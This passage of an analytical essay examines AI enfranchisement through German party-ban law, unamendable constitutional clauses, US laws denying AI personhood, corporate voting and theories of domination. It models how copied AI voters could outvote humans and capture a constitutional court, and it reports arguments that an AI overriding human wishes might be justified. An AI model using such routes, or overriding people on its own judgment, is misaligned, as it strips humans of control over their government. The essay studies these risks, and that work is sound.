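His hope of a revival assumes that people who lose their democracy can want it back and eventually get it. Germans regained theirs only after losing a war. If AI voters permanently outnumbered humans, humans could unanimously want their old influence back and still lose every vote.

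In his earlier writing on democracy, Kelsen defended special majorities for changes to basic rights because they protect the minority. Both he and Loewenstein would accept a rule that some changes need two-thirds of the votes, so their dispute is mainly about banning parties.

### Party bans from 1952 to 2024

Article 21 of the Basic Law makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the state's existence. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), only the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat (the chamber that represents the state governments) can ask for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. Six of the eight judges who hear the case must agree. The party then has to dissolve, and its deputies lose their seats.

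| Party | Earlier election result | Length of the case | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socialist Reich Party (SRP), successor to the Nazis | 11% in Lower Saxony, 1951 | 11 months | Ban, 1952 |
| Communist Party (KPD) | 2.2% nationally, 1953 | Nearly 5 years | Ban, 1956 |
| National Democratic Party (NPD), far right | 0.3% nationally, 1998 | About 2 years | Court stopped the case, 2003 |
| NPD, second case | 1.3% nationally, 2013 | About 3 years | No ban, 2017 |
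| NPD, renamed Die Heimat | 0.1% nationally, 2021 | 4½ years | Loss of state funding, 2024 |

In the SRP case the judges had to define the free democratic basic order. Their list included human rights, independent courts, more than one party, and equal chances for every party, with the right to form an opposition. Schmitt had argued in 1932 that a state could not protect the parties' equal chance without denying it to at least one of them, and the judges were willing to do so.

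When it outlawed the Communist Party, the Federal Constitutional Court held that it could ban a party with no hope of reaching its goals if that party fought the constitutional order actively and systematically. By a common estimate, prosecutors opened more than 100,000 investigations into suspected communists between 1951 and 1968, and courts sentenced several thousand people. Kelsen's supporters can fairly cite this record, because a party with 2 per cent of the vote was not close to taking over West Germany.

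The first case against the NPD failed instead because the domestic intelligence agency had informants among the party's leaders, so the judges could not tell how much of the evidence reflected the party and how much reflected the state (Theil, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, 2017). The Federal Constitutional Court's later *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) made freedom from state interference a requirement for any ban and described a ban as the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one".

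In the second case, summarized in *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the court found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state built on an ethnic "people's community", and that it worked systematically towards this. But the court refused the ban because it saw no sign that the party would succeed. This overturned the position of 1956, and a party must now have some real prospect of achieving its aims before the court will ban it.

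Parliament responded by amending the Basic Law in 2017 so that the court could exclude a party with such aims from state funding, even if the party had little chance of achieving them. In January 2024 the court excluded Die Heimat from state funding for six years.

### The AfD in late 2026

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) has the prospects that the NPD lacked. It won 20.8 per cent of the vote in the 2025 federal election. Infokava's *AfD could lead a German state for the first time* reports that in September 2026 the party won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt and 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. Its candidate for state premier, Ulrich Siegmund, was to stand in a secret ballot on 8 December. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an* explains that if two rounds failed and parliament declined to dissolve itself, a simple majority of the votes cast would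 be enough in the third round.

The dispute over the AfD is therefore about its aims. In May 2025 the intelligence agency classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist. In February 2026 a court in Cologne suspended the classification until it decides the main case. According to Reuters' *Verfassungsschutz darf AfD vorerst nicht als gesichert rechtsextrem einstufen* (2026), the judges still strongly suspected the party of anti-constitutional aims. They considered some of its demands, such as a ban on minarets, incompatible with religious freedom and human dignity, but were not sufficiently certain that such aims shaped the party as a whole. The main hearing is due to begin in March 2027.

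The ruling does not bind the Constitutional Court, because a classification by an intelligence agency is not a ban, as Euronews' *Verwaltungsgericht stoppt AfD-Einstufung als rechtsextrem vorerst* (2026) points out. But it gives cautious politicians a reason to wait. By early December nobody had applied for a ban, and the state and federal interior ministers had ended a conference without agreeing on a next step, according to Knauth's *Hamburg* (2026). Georg Maier, Thuringia's interior minister, told Deutschlandfunk that applying was a constitutional duty (*Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten*, 2026). His federal counterpart, Alexander Dobrindt, wants to beat the AfD by governing well, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports.

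Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, want ban proceedings against the AfD but do not expect the whole party to be banned, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). In a May 2026 opinion poll reported in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

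The court can ban a party only if it has a real chance of success, so it will refuse to ban one that is still small. Kelsen's objection is strongest once the party is large, because a ban then takes away the party that millions of people chose, including more than two in five voters in Saxony-Anhalt.

Politicians have also prepared for the possibility that the AfD will govern. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Bundestag has passed a reform allowing the intelligence services to limit cooperation with a state if cooperating would seriously endanger overriding security interests. The interior ministers have abolished their rule that decisions must be unanimous. These steps reduce the damage that one state's government could do to the others without overriding the voters' choice of government.

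### A ban on a party that had governed

The European Court of Human Rights reviewed a ban on a much more successful party. The Turkish party Refah (Welfare), which had Islamist roots, won about 21 per cent of the vote in December 1995 and became the largest party in parliament. Its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister of a coalition in June 1996. While Erbakan was still in office, the chief prosecutor applied to Turkey's Constitutional Court for a ban. Erbakan resigned in June 1997 under pressure from the army, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998.

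In 2003 the Strasbourg court unanimously upheld the ban on Refah. It said that a party may campaign to change even a state's constitutional foundations, but only if it uses lawful and democratic means and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. The judges found that Refah failed the second condition, mainly because of speeches in which its leaders supported separate legal systems for different religious communities and the application of Islamic law. They also noted that some leaders had left open the use of force.

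Refah could not have carried out such a programme in 1997, since it held fewer than a third of the seats and governed with a secular partner. The judges cited polls that predicted much larger gains and held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans. Critics object that the ruling rests on a forecast about a party that had governed for a year without introducing any of the measures in question. The objection is serious, but there is also a strong reply, which is that a state that waited for proof might no longer have independent judges to weigh it.

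The ban on Refah kept the movement out of government for nearly five years but did not stop it. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Refah's former mayor of Istanbul, helped to found the AKP in 2001. The party won 34 per cent of the vote and nearly two-thirds of the seats in November 2002, three months before the Strasbourg judgment. In 2008 six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to ban the AKP, one short of the seven the law required. Two years later voters approved constitutional changes, proposed by the AKP, that enlarged the court to 17 judges.

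### Clauses that no majority may amend

Article 79 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* requires amendments to change the text expressly, because Weimar governments had passed laws that departed from the constitution while leaving its wording unchanged. Amendments also need two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. The third paragraph forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their part in making law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

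Article 79(3) would have made the Enabling Act of 1933 void whatever the size of the majority. Unlike a party ban, it applies according to what a law would do, regardless of the motives of those who vote for it. It also leaves every party free to campaign.

The obvious weakness of Article 79(3) is that it does not list itself among the things it protects. A two-thirds majority could repeal it and then, in a second vote, abolish whatever it had protected, following the prescribed procedure each time. Hungary's new majority did much the same in 2010 when it deleted a four-fifths rule by a two-thirds vote. Portugal's parliament had done so in 1989 when it removed collective ownership from the list of principles that amendments had to respect, which cleared the way for privatisation.

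Yaniv Roznai, an Israeli constitutional scholar, argues in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that courts should not let a parliament repeal an unamendable clause and then change what it protected. The constitution gives parliament its power to amend, so parliament can't use that power to remove the limits on it. Unamendable clauses would also be pointless if parliament could evade them in two votes, and Roznai thinks judges should read them as barring their own repeal. Most German constitutional lawyers take this view of Article 79(3).

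The argument is persuasive as an account of what the drafters meant. In practice, it depends on a court being willing to strike down the initial amendment, even though the text of that amendment abolishes nothing. Portugal's courts did not block a similar change in 1989.

Roznai accepts that the people, as distinct from parliament, can replace a constitution entirely. The Basic Law also allows for this in Article 146, which says it will lapse when a constitution that the German people have freely adopted takes effect. In 2009 the Constitutional Court left open whether dignity, freedom and equality would bind the people even then. If AI systems were part of the people, they would vote on the new constitution.

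### How far a higher threshold would delay AI voters

In the earlier example, humans cast 100 million votes, and one side has the support of 20 per cent of human voters and 95 per cent of the AIs. If seats are proportional to votes, the vote formula gives the number of AI votes that side needs as the threshold rises.

| Share of votes required | AI votes needed | AI share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
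| One half | 67 million | 40% |
| Two-thirds | 165 million | 62% |
| Three-quarters | 275 million | 73% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.4 billion | 93% |
| 95% or more | No number is enough | – |

If the threshold rose from two-thirds to three-quarters, the bloc would need less than one further doubling to meet it, and if it rose to nine-tenths, about three. A threshold at or above the bloc's level of unity does stop it, since every 100 new copies add at most 95 votes for the change and at least five against.

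This barrier could fail, because it depends on the assumption that 95 per cent of the copies would vote for the change, and whoever trains them might raise that share. If every copy voted for the change, 1.5 billion of them would reach even a 95 per cent threshold. A threshold that high would also let a small minority, human or AI, block any amendment, including one to limit copying.

An amendment to the Basic Law also needs 46 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber. The state governments cast these votes. A bloc of AI voters registered around Frankfurt's data centres might win Hesse, but Hesse has only five votes. The owner of the copies would have to spread them over many states, which is easier to do with software than with people.

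A more secure rule would count human votes separately and require an amendment to win a majority of them as well as two-thirds of all votes. The side in the example, with 20 per cent of the humans, would then fail however many copies it had. Repealing the rule would have to require the same double majority, or the bloc would repeal it first. But the rule would give humans a permanent veto, which they could use to defend decent arrangements or to keep AI systems in servitude.

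### Party bans against an AI majority

An AI bloc could go from having no real chance of power to holding a majority much faster than any party in the German cases. With one million copies and no human support, an AI party would have about 1 per cent of the vote, less than the NPD in 2013. Seven doublings later it would have 128 million copies and a majority. The quickest German ban took 11 months, which might be too slow. The court could respond by treating the ability to copy voters as a prospect of success in itself, which would stretch its 2017 reasoning only a little.

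Showing that the party had unconstitutional aims would be harder. An AI majority might want a larger budget for energy and research, keep every party legal and hold every election on time. None of this would conflict with dignity, democracy or the rule of law as the court defines them. The party's opponents could argue that copying voters destroys the equal chance for parties that the judges listed in 1952. But a party that wins by adding lawful voters has not obviously denied anyone a chance, and parties have always gained from higher turnout among their supporters.

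A ban would fit better if a company had instructed its copies to vote for a party that planned a dictatorship. The instructions might be in the training data or the company's records, and the judges could order the company to produce them. Gathering other evidence could raise the same problem as in the first NPD case. If the state's agencies had been monitoring the AI voters, or had access to their weights, the party could claim that the state had planted the hostile statements. That claim would be harder to refute than it was when the informants were human, because a small change to one set of weights would alter what every copy said.

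A ban would also leave the party's supporters free to vote for another party. Refah's supporters needed several years to build a successor that could win an election. AI voters could move to an existing party the same day, and that party might have human leaders, an old name and a harmless programme.

Above all, a party can be banned only if someone applies for the ban. In Turkey, a prosecutor brought the case against Refah while the party was in government. In Germany, an AI-backed majority that controlled both chambers and the government would control every body with the right to apply, and it would be unlikely to seek a ban on itself. The Bundesrat might stay outside its control for a while, since state elections fall on different dates. A German ban would have to come before the election, when the evidence was weakest.

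### Unamendable clauses before and after AI systems have the vote

Article 79(3) could have its greatest effect when parliament first considers giving AI systems the vote. In 1990 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let some foreign residents of Schleswig-Holstein vote in local elections. It held that "the people" in Article 20, from whom all state authority comes, means German citizens. An ordinary law therefore could not give AI systems the vote in national elections unless they were citizens. Because Article 79(3) protects the principles of Article 20 from amendment, lawyers would argue that even an amendment could not redefine "the people" to include them.

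In the same ruling, the judges remarked that a parliament that wanted more residents to vote could make it easier to become a citizen. Citizenship depends largely on ordinary statute, so a simple majority might try to get around the ruling by naturalising AI systems. No German court has ruled on whether a program could be a citizen. A decision would probably depend on whether the judges thought that a people could include beings whose number a company decides.

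If the court accepted AI systems as citizens, the unamendable clause would protect their votes, because equal votes are part of the democracy it protects. If a human majority later passed an amendment to take the vote away from AI systems, split one vote among copies or count human votes separately, the court could declare it void. The court might also ban a party that campaigned to exclude AI citizens because they are AI, on reasoning close to its objection to the NPD, which wanted to sort citizens by descent. Whether these would be proper uses of the Basic Law or perversions of it depends on whether AI citizens have the moral standing that the law would have given them.

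The clause also depends on the judges who apply it. Each chamber of parliament elects eight of the 16 judges by a two-thirds majority, for a single 12-year term. In December 2024 parliament wrote the number of judges and the length of their terms into the Basic Law, so a simple majority can no longer pack the court as Fidesz did in Hungary. But it left the two-thirds rule in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change.

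If the eight judges of one panel retired at even intervals and an AI-backed majority chose every successor, it would have picked three of them after four and a half years and five, a majority of the panel, after seven and a half. It would only have to prefer candidates who already read "the people" broadly and the limits on amendment narrowly, without giving any judge orders. Such candidates exist in every generation of lawyers.

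## US state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Four US states have passed laws that stop their judges from recognising an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties. The laws prevent AI systems from gaining rights through those states' courts, but they do not deal directly with voting, which would be a later step. In Germany, by contrast, judges could one day admit AI voters by reading "the people" broadly.

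### The four laws

The oldest of these laws, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), is one short section and dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its supporters mostly wanted to stop environmental and animal rights campaigners from winning personhood for rivers and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). North Dakota changed the general definition of "person" in its state code through North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023). Tennessee did the same in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) names the bodies it binds, including the courts and the Legislature.

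| State | Year passed | Operative words | How the law works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | General ban that overrides other state laws; existing companies remain persons |
| North Dakota | 2023 | "Person" "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" | Changes the definition of "person" |
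| Utah | 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Binds courts, the Legislature and local councils |
| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" "does not include artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program" (official summary) | Changes the definition of "person" |

North Dakota's law passed by 85 votes to 5 in the House and 47 to 0 in the Senate. Tennessee's passed by 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. Utah's was more contentious, with a party-line vote of 19 to 6 in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

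Legislators have introduced bills of this kind in twelve states since 2022. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of all twelve, reports that many of the bills share nearly identical wording and that hardly anybody has organised against them. Some go further than the four laws. Ohio's bill would declare that no AI system can be conscious, and Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from marrying. Sponsors have given religious reasons, and have said they want to protect children from chatbots and stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

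The Tennessee sponsors also pointed to candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Their law would make it harder for a chatbot to hold office, but it would not stop a human candidate from promising to do whatever a chatbot advised.

### Oklahoma, Kentucky and public opinion

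In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill to deny AI legal personhood. Its sponsor, the Republican Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. He gave the example of a company that blames its self-driving car for a crash. The bill then stalled in the Senate, along with his two other AI bills. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that he will look for ways to bring some of the ideas back.

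In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel has asked for a similar bill for the 2027 session. She wants to prevent criminals from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI system they used, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Camuel is a Democrat (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*), so the idea is no longer only a Republican one.

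Public opinion favours the sponsors' position. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,585 registered voters that Noble Predictive Insights carried out from 1 to 4 June. Of these voters, 77 per cent said that AI should always be a tool under human control, 11 per cent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 per cent were unsure. Support for eligibility was 11 per cent among both Republicans and Democrats. It was higher among voters aged 18 to 29 (21 per cent) and Black voters (24 per cent), though these smaller groups have larger margins of error.

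The poll question combined "rights or personhood", so the result doesn't distinguish people who would let an AI system sign contracts from people who would let it vote. Support for AI voting is probably lower than 11 per cent. Respondents were also reacting to AI as they knew it in 2026. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were imagining a world that had had digital minds for ten years, and their median forecast was that 30 per cent of citizens would support civil rights for those minds.

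### Why personhood is not the vote

Legal personhood does not by itself give an entity, such as a company, the right to vote. In the United States, that right usually depends on citizenship. The constitutions of all four states already limit voting to US citizens, so an AI system that a Utah court recognised as a person still could not vote. The personhood laws therefore add little direct protection against AI voters.

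They also leave the most important decision, who is a US citizen, to federal law. Congress can change the rules on naturalisation by ordinary statute. The Fourteenth Amendment refers to "persons born or naturalized in the United States", so federal courts would have to decide whether an AI system could be such a person, and Idaho's definition would not bind them. If the courts ruled that it could, AI systems naturalised by Congress would be "citizens of the United States" under the state constitutions, and could claim the vote without any change in state law.

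Legal personhood matters more where voters do not have to be citizens. Takoma Park, Maryland, for example, lets noncitizen residents vote in city elections. An AI system that counted as a person there would be closer to qualifying to vote, though it would still need a legal address.

The federal system would limit the damage if one state enfranchised AI. A billion AI voters in California could decide its 54 of the 538 electoral votes, its 52 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and its two senators, but they could not vote in Ohio's elections. To win the presidency, an AI bloc would also need electoral votes from other states. But Idaho's law would not protect its residents from a president who won because of AI votes in larger states.

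All four laws are ordinary statutes, so a simple majority can repeal them. Utah's purports to bind the Legislature, but a later Legislature can still repeal it. This weakness is less serious while AI systems cannot vote, because only politicians elected by humans can repeal the laws. They might still do so if a party expected to gain from AI votes, or if a company that could supply those votes paid for the party's campaign. A state constitutional clause reserving the vote for human beings would be harder to remove, although the German example suggests that it would still depend on the judges.

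Utah's law may not survive even that long. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has asked a state court to strike it down. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional on its face. It also argues that legislators have taken over a question that belongs to the courts. If the group wins, judges in Utah could again consider personhood for AI, even though the case is about animals.

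### Company votes in Delaware

A few small towns in Delaware, including Fenwick Island, let companies that own property there vote in local elections. Each company votes through a person it authorises. The city of Newark let companies vote in a June 2018 referendum on borrowing money for public works, and one property manager reportedly cast 31 votes on behalf of different companies. Newark later changed its rules. In 2023 the council of another town, Seaford, voted to admit companies to its elections, but the change needed the state legislature's approval and did not get it.

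The Newark vote is a small example of copying without AI. Anyone can set up a company in a day for a few hundred dollars, and whoever controls the company decides its vote. The 31 votes were presumably identical, and so more uniform than the 95 per cent in the vote formula. The property requirement kept the number down because land is harder to multiply than companies, though an owner might get round this by dividing a holding among several companies.

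The state laws on AI personhood don't stop AI systems from voting through companies. Idaho and Tennessee expressly keep companies as legal persons, and according to AI Frontiers, the laws do not address whether a non-person can run one. An AI system that managed a property company in Fenwick Island could decide how the company voted, even if the law regarded the system as an object. A human would have to cast the ballot, but the system might choose who did.

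In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could own and operate, with no human shareholders. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that such corporations could end up ruling people, with no human to hold accountable, and that prison, the ultimate deterrent for a human executive, would not deter a machine. Milei replied that legal status would make AI agents easier to govern, since the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

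Milei is right that a registered company is easier to fine than an unregistered program. But his answer assumes that the authorities will stay independent of the companies. That is less certain if thousands of AI-owned companies are the main taxpayers in a district, and least certain in a town where those companies can also vote. A state that wanted to keep AI systems out of its elections would therefore have to restrict voting by companies as well as by AI systems.

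### Are the bans premature?

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make the fullest case for refusing AI personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They argue that the rights of a natural person rest on consciousness, and that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Even if today's leading systems were conscious, they argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because these systems increasingly work as swarms. They also oppose giving AI systems the legal personhood that companies have. Their recommendations include control by natural persons and a registration system.

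In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) describes a person as an entity with "superpowers", the first being "controlling the political process with votes". Adult citizens have this power, but not all persons do. The point about swarms is more useful for the electoral question. If nobody can say where one AI system ends and the next begins, an election official cannot decide how many voters to register.

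Hoel also says it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because the systems run on silicon, whereas the Ohio bill's sponsor expects AI never to become sentient. An argument based on the architecture of current systems might not apply to systems built differently, but the four laws cover any future AI.

Heather Alexander, a legal scholar, and Lucius Caviola take the opposite view in AI Frontiers. They argue that a limited legal status might one day help hold advanced agents responsible for harm, though they don't think today's language models should be persons. If an agent has goals of its own and needs money or computing power to pursue them, a court could influence it by threatening to take those resources away, whether or not it feels anything. They also think that legislatures should not try to settle whether AI can be conscious, and that bans on AI personhood may be hard to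 undo.

They accept that copying is a real danger but propose a narrower law, which might ban only AI voting. They also suggest that taking part in elections might align AI systems with human norms of civic duty. That is speculative, and testing it would be risky because the AI voters in the first large-scale experiment could elect the government that judged its results.

The narrower law is the better barrier against an electoral takeover because it targets the vote itself and wouldn't require anyone to decide whether AI systems are conscious or can own property. Hoel and Aguirre would still have reason to worry about what comes next, since an AI system that could own property could also spend money on politics. The US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government may not ban independent political spending by corporations, and lawyers for an AI person would surely cite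 that ruling.

Tony Rost, who heads an organisation called The Harder Problem, notes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that none of the laws or bills he examined has a sunset clause or requires a scientific review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a major scientific finding could trigger a review.

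A review seems sensible for laws about consciousness, where the evidence may change, but a sunset clause would be dangerous in a law about voting. The reason to keep AI systems off the electoral roll is that their owners can copy them, and no discovery about their inner lives would change that. If the ban could lapse, its opponents could end it without a majority by delaying the renewal, perhaps in a year when the legislature was divided.

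### Who could suspend a voter?

A future state might recognise AI systems as natural persons and give them the vote, but still keep the reversible off-switch that Alexander and Simon defend. In their proposal, a periodic or continual safety review, possibly carried out by a trusted AI system, would check whether a suspension was still justified. They present this as a fallback in case somebody builds such systems, and do not recommend building them.

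Even a justified suspension could overturn an election result. In the earlier example, 67 million AI voters give a bare majority to a side with 20 per cent of the human vote. If inspectors found a dangerous fault in the AIs' shared weights, they would have good reason to suspend every copy at once, and that side's share of the vote would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

Each obvious candidate to hold the switch has a drawback. If the developer held it, a private company could remove millions of voters. A government agency would answer to ministers who were standing for re-election. Judges would be more independent, but they might need weeks to hear a case that is urgent according to the safety argument. A reviewing AI could act in seconds, but it might share the voters' fault if it was a copy of them or came from the same company.

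The comparison with detention does not solve this, because a suspended AI system cannot fill in a ballot. People awaiting trial in US jails keep the right to vote if they are otherwise eligible, and in *O'Brien v. Skinner* (1974) the Supreme Court held that New York could not deny them every means of voting. An AI system could vote before its suspension, but the inspectors would be suspending it because they no longer trusted its judgment or motives, and its ballot would be open to the same doubt.

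The state could forbid suspensions in the month before an election, but a dangerous system could then plan to act during that month. Postponing the election instead would let whoever controls suspensions choose its date. If AI persons had a right to continued existence but no vote, the state could suspend a dangerous system on election day without changing the result.

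## Whether rule by a well-meaning AI majority would be a loss of control

Nearly everyone would call rule by hostile AI voters a loss of control. It is harder to say what humans would lose if the AI majority treated them well.

Suppose a country gives AI systems the vote through ordinary legislation after an open debate, and AIs then cast 150 million votes while humans cast 100 million. One party wins 95 per cent of the AI vote and 40 per cent of the human vote, which gives it 73 per cent overall. It holds every election on time and leaves the courts and the press alone. Within ten years it doubles the average human income. It sets up a human assembly to advise on new laws, and follows the advice nine times out of ten. But the party would win by 142.5 million votes to 107.5 million even if every human voted against it, and the ratio of AI voters to human voters never falls.

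### Three kinds of definition

Definitions of loss of control differ in whether they concern oversight of AI systems, influence over what happens, or how bad the outcome is. Under the European Union's definition, which concerns oversight, the humans in this country had largely lost control when the systems became citizens, before the election.

The answer is mixed under the influence definitions. Chin and colleagues propose judging people's influence by their ability to reach their goals. By that measure, most of these humans are better off than before, because they are richer and the government usually does what their assembly asks. But they achieve a goal only when AI voters share it or don't mind it.

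Definitions based on outcomes, such as Stix and colleagues' "Strict" category, do not count the case as a loss of control, because nobody in the country has suffered any harm.

| Kind of definition | Loss of control under the well-meaning majority? | If the majority turned hostile but had not yet acted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Influence | Partly | Yes, once it stopped listening |
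| Outcome | No | No, until the harm came |

Anyone relying on an outcome definition would therefore notice the danger only when it was too late to vote against it. A better test is whether humans can direct, correct or replace what governs them. These humans can sometimes correct their government by persuading it. To replace it, they would all have to vote together and have the support of a sixth of the AI voters, up from the 5 per cent who already vote against the AI majority. Much of the dispute is about whether that sixth could ever be persuaded.

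### Domination by a kind ruler

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition (which long predates the American party), holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. In his view, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without the other having any control over the interference, even if they never do interfere. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

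Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* compares theories that justify a state by its benefits, by the merits of its rulers, or by the will of its people. The government in the example would do well on the first two. Pettit argues that only the third kind of theory, in the version where people control the state, protects individuals from domination. Citizens can have this control without getting their way. According to the publisher's summary of Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, state coercion is not subjection as long as citizens share equally in control over those in power.

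Everyone in the example formally shares control equally, because everyone has one vote. Under a stricter test, described in a teaching handout from Colorado State University (2025), people who dislike a government measure should have reason to think it was just tough luck that the vote went against them. A farmer who loses a vote on an airport can think so if she was on the winning side over schools the year before, but a human in the example who always loses to the same bloc on how much land to give to data centres cannot. According to an essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Pettit regards such "sticky" minorities as a weakness of representative government in general, so the problem is not specific to AI.

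Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to AI in 2023. He argued that even a friendly superintelligence would make humans unfree, because the final check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a machine far cleverer than they are. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that by the same reasoning people should hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could stop him. Many people who value freedom do not hope for that.

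Luck then imagines a future humanity that has grown decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human wishes would let this happen, but one that could override them would prevent it. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler who steps in only for the right reasons, as good parents do with children. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly observes that machines with better morals might take away people's freedom to favour their own tribe, and that losing the freedom to behave badly "isn't always a bad thing".

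Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works and even more so if they don't. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. His example supports a power to prevent atrocities, which could be given to a court or created by treaty, but it gives no reason for an AI majority to decide every tax bill as well.

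### Permanent losers and benevolent guardians

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano treats the persistent minority as a problem separate from oppression. A majority might sincerely try to treat the minority well but still act on its own idea of what the minority needs, shaped by its own interests and experience. He argues that democracy has authority because it publicly treats citizens as equals, and that this authority weakens over people who always lose.

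If the government follows human advice nine times out of ten, it might reject the tenth piece of advice at random, or it might reject advice whenever AIs and humans want different things. In the second case, humans would get their way only when the AIs didn't object. The assembly's rate of agreement with the government could be the same in both cases, so an observer would have to look only at votes where the AIs had something to lose.

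Yuxin Su (2019) argues in a thesis that democracy, like a fair game, should be able to justify itself to its "constant losers", and proposes assessing their position by their deliberative power. By that measure, it would presumably matter whether human arguments ever change AI votes. Hobbs (2017) asks in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design* how institutions can give minorities the capacity to have their interests heard in government. The human assembly would be one such institution, though a weak one, because the majority that created it could abolish it.

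In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl argues against the old idea that wise and good guardians should rule. He starts from the presumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests, so anyone who wants to decide for them must first show otherwise. He adds that governing requires technical knowledge but also choices between competing goods and between risks, which experts have no special skill in making. He also argues that people who never govern themselves lose the chance to grow by doing so.

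AI voters might know far more than any human expert, which would weaken Dahl's point about knowledge but not his other points. Someone who knows how a pension reform will affect growth must still decide how much growth to give up for security. But the AIs in the example are fellow voters rather than guardians in Dahl's sense, and humans still vote, campaign and hold office. Dahl also thought the demos should include nearly all adults who have to obey its laws. If AI systems count as adults for this purpose, a state that refused them the vote would itself be practising guardianship.

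### Minorities that live under others' majorities

Many human groups will never outvote their neighbours, and some live well. Swedish speakers make up about 5 per cent of Finland's population. The constitution makes Swedish a national language, and the party that represents most Swedish speakers has sat in most post-war governments. It would be strange to say they have lost control of their country.

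The party of Finland's Swedish-speaking minority keeps entering government because Finnish speakers disagree with one another and need coalition partners. The Catholic minority in Northern Ireland had no such opportunity. The Unionist Party won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972, and Catholics faced discrimination in housing and public jobs for much of that time. Their position improved partly because the British government could intervene, but no higher government could overrule a national AI majority. The Finnish comparison therefore supports the case for AI majority rule only if AI voters are divided enough to need human allies, which they would not be if 95 per cent of them voted the same way.

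A different argument draws on the end of white minority rule in South Africa. White South Africans, a little over a tenth of the population, had elected the country's governments by themselves for decades. After the 1994 election they could no longer do so, even if they all voted together. They lost control, but few people now think this wronged them, because they had never been entitled to govern everyone else alone. If AI systems have an equal claim to a say in government, the humans in the example have lost the same kind of privilege. The parallel fails in one important respect, because companies manufactured the AI majority.

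A human-only government would rule AI systems much as the AI majority rules humans, except that the AIs would not even have a vote. On Pettit's theory, that is the worse kind of domination if AI systems can be free or unfree at all. If they cannot, humans have given up control of their government without sparing anyone from domination. The objection from domination shows that the humans in the example have lost something, but it cannot settle the matter by itself, because whether anyone had a right to take it depends on the moral status of the AI voters.

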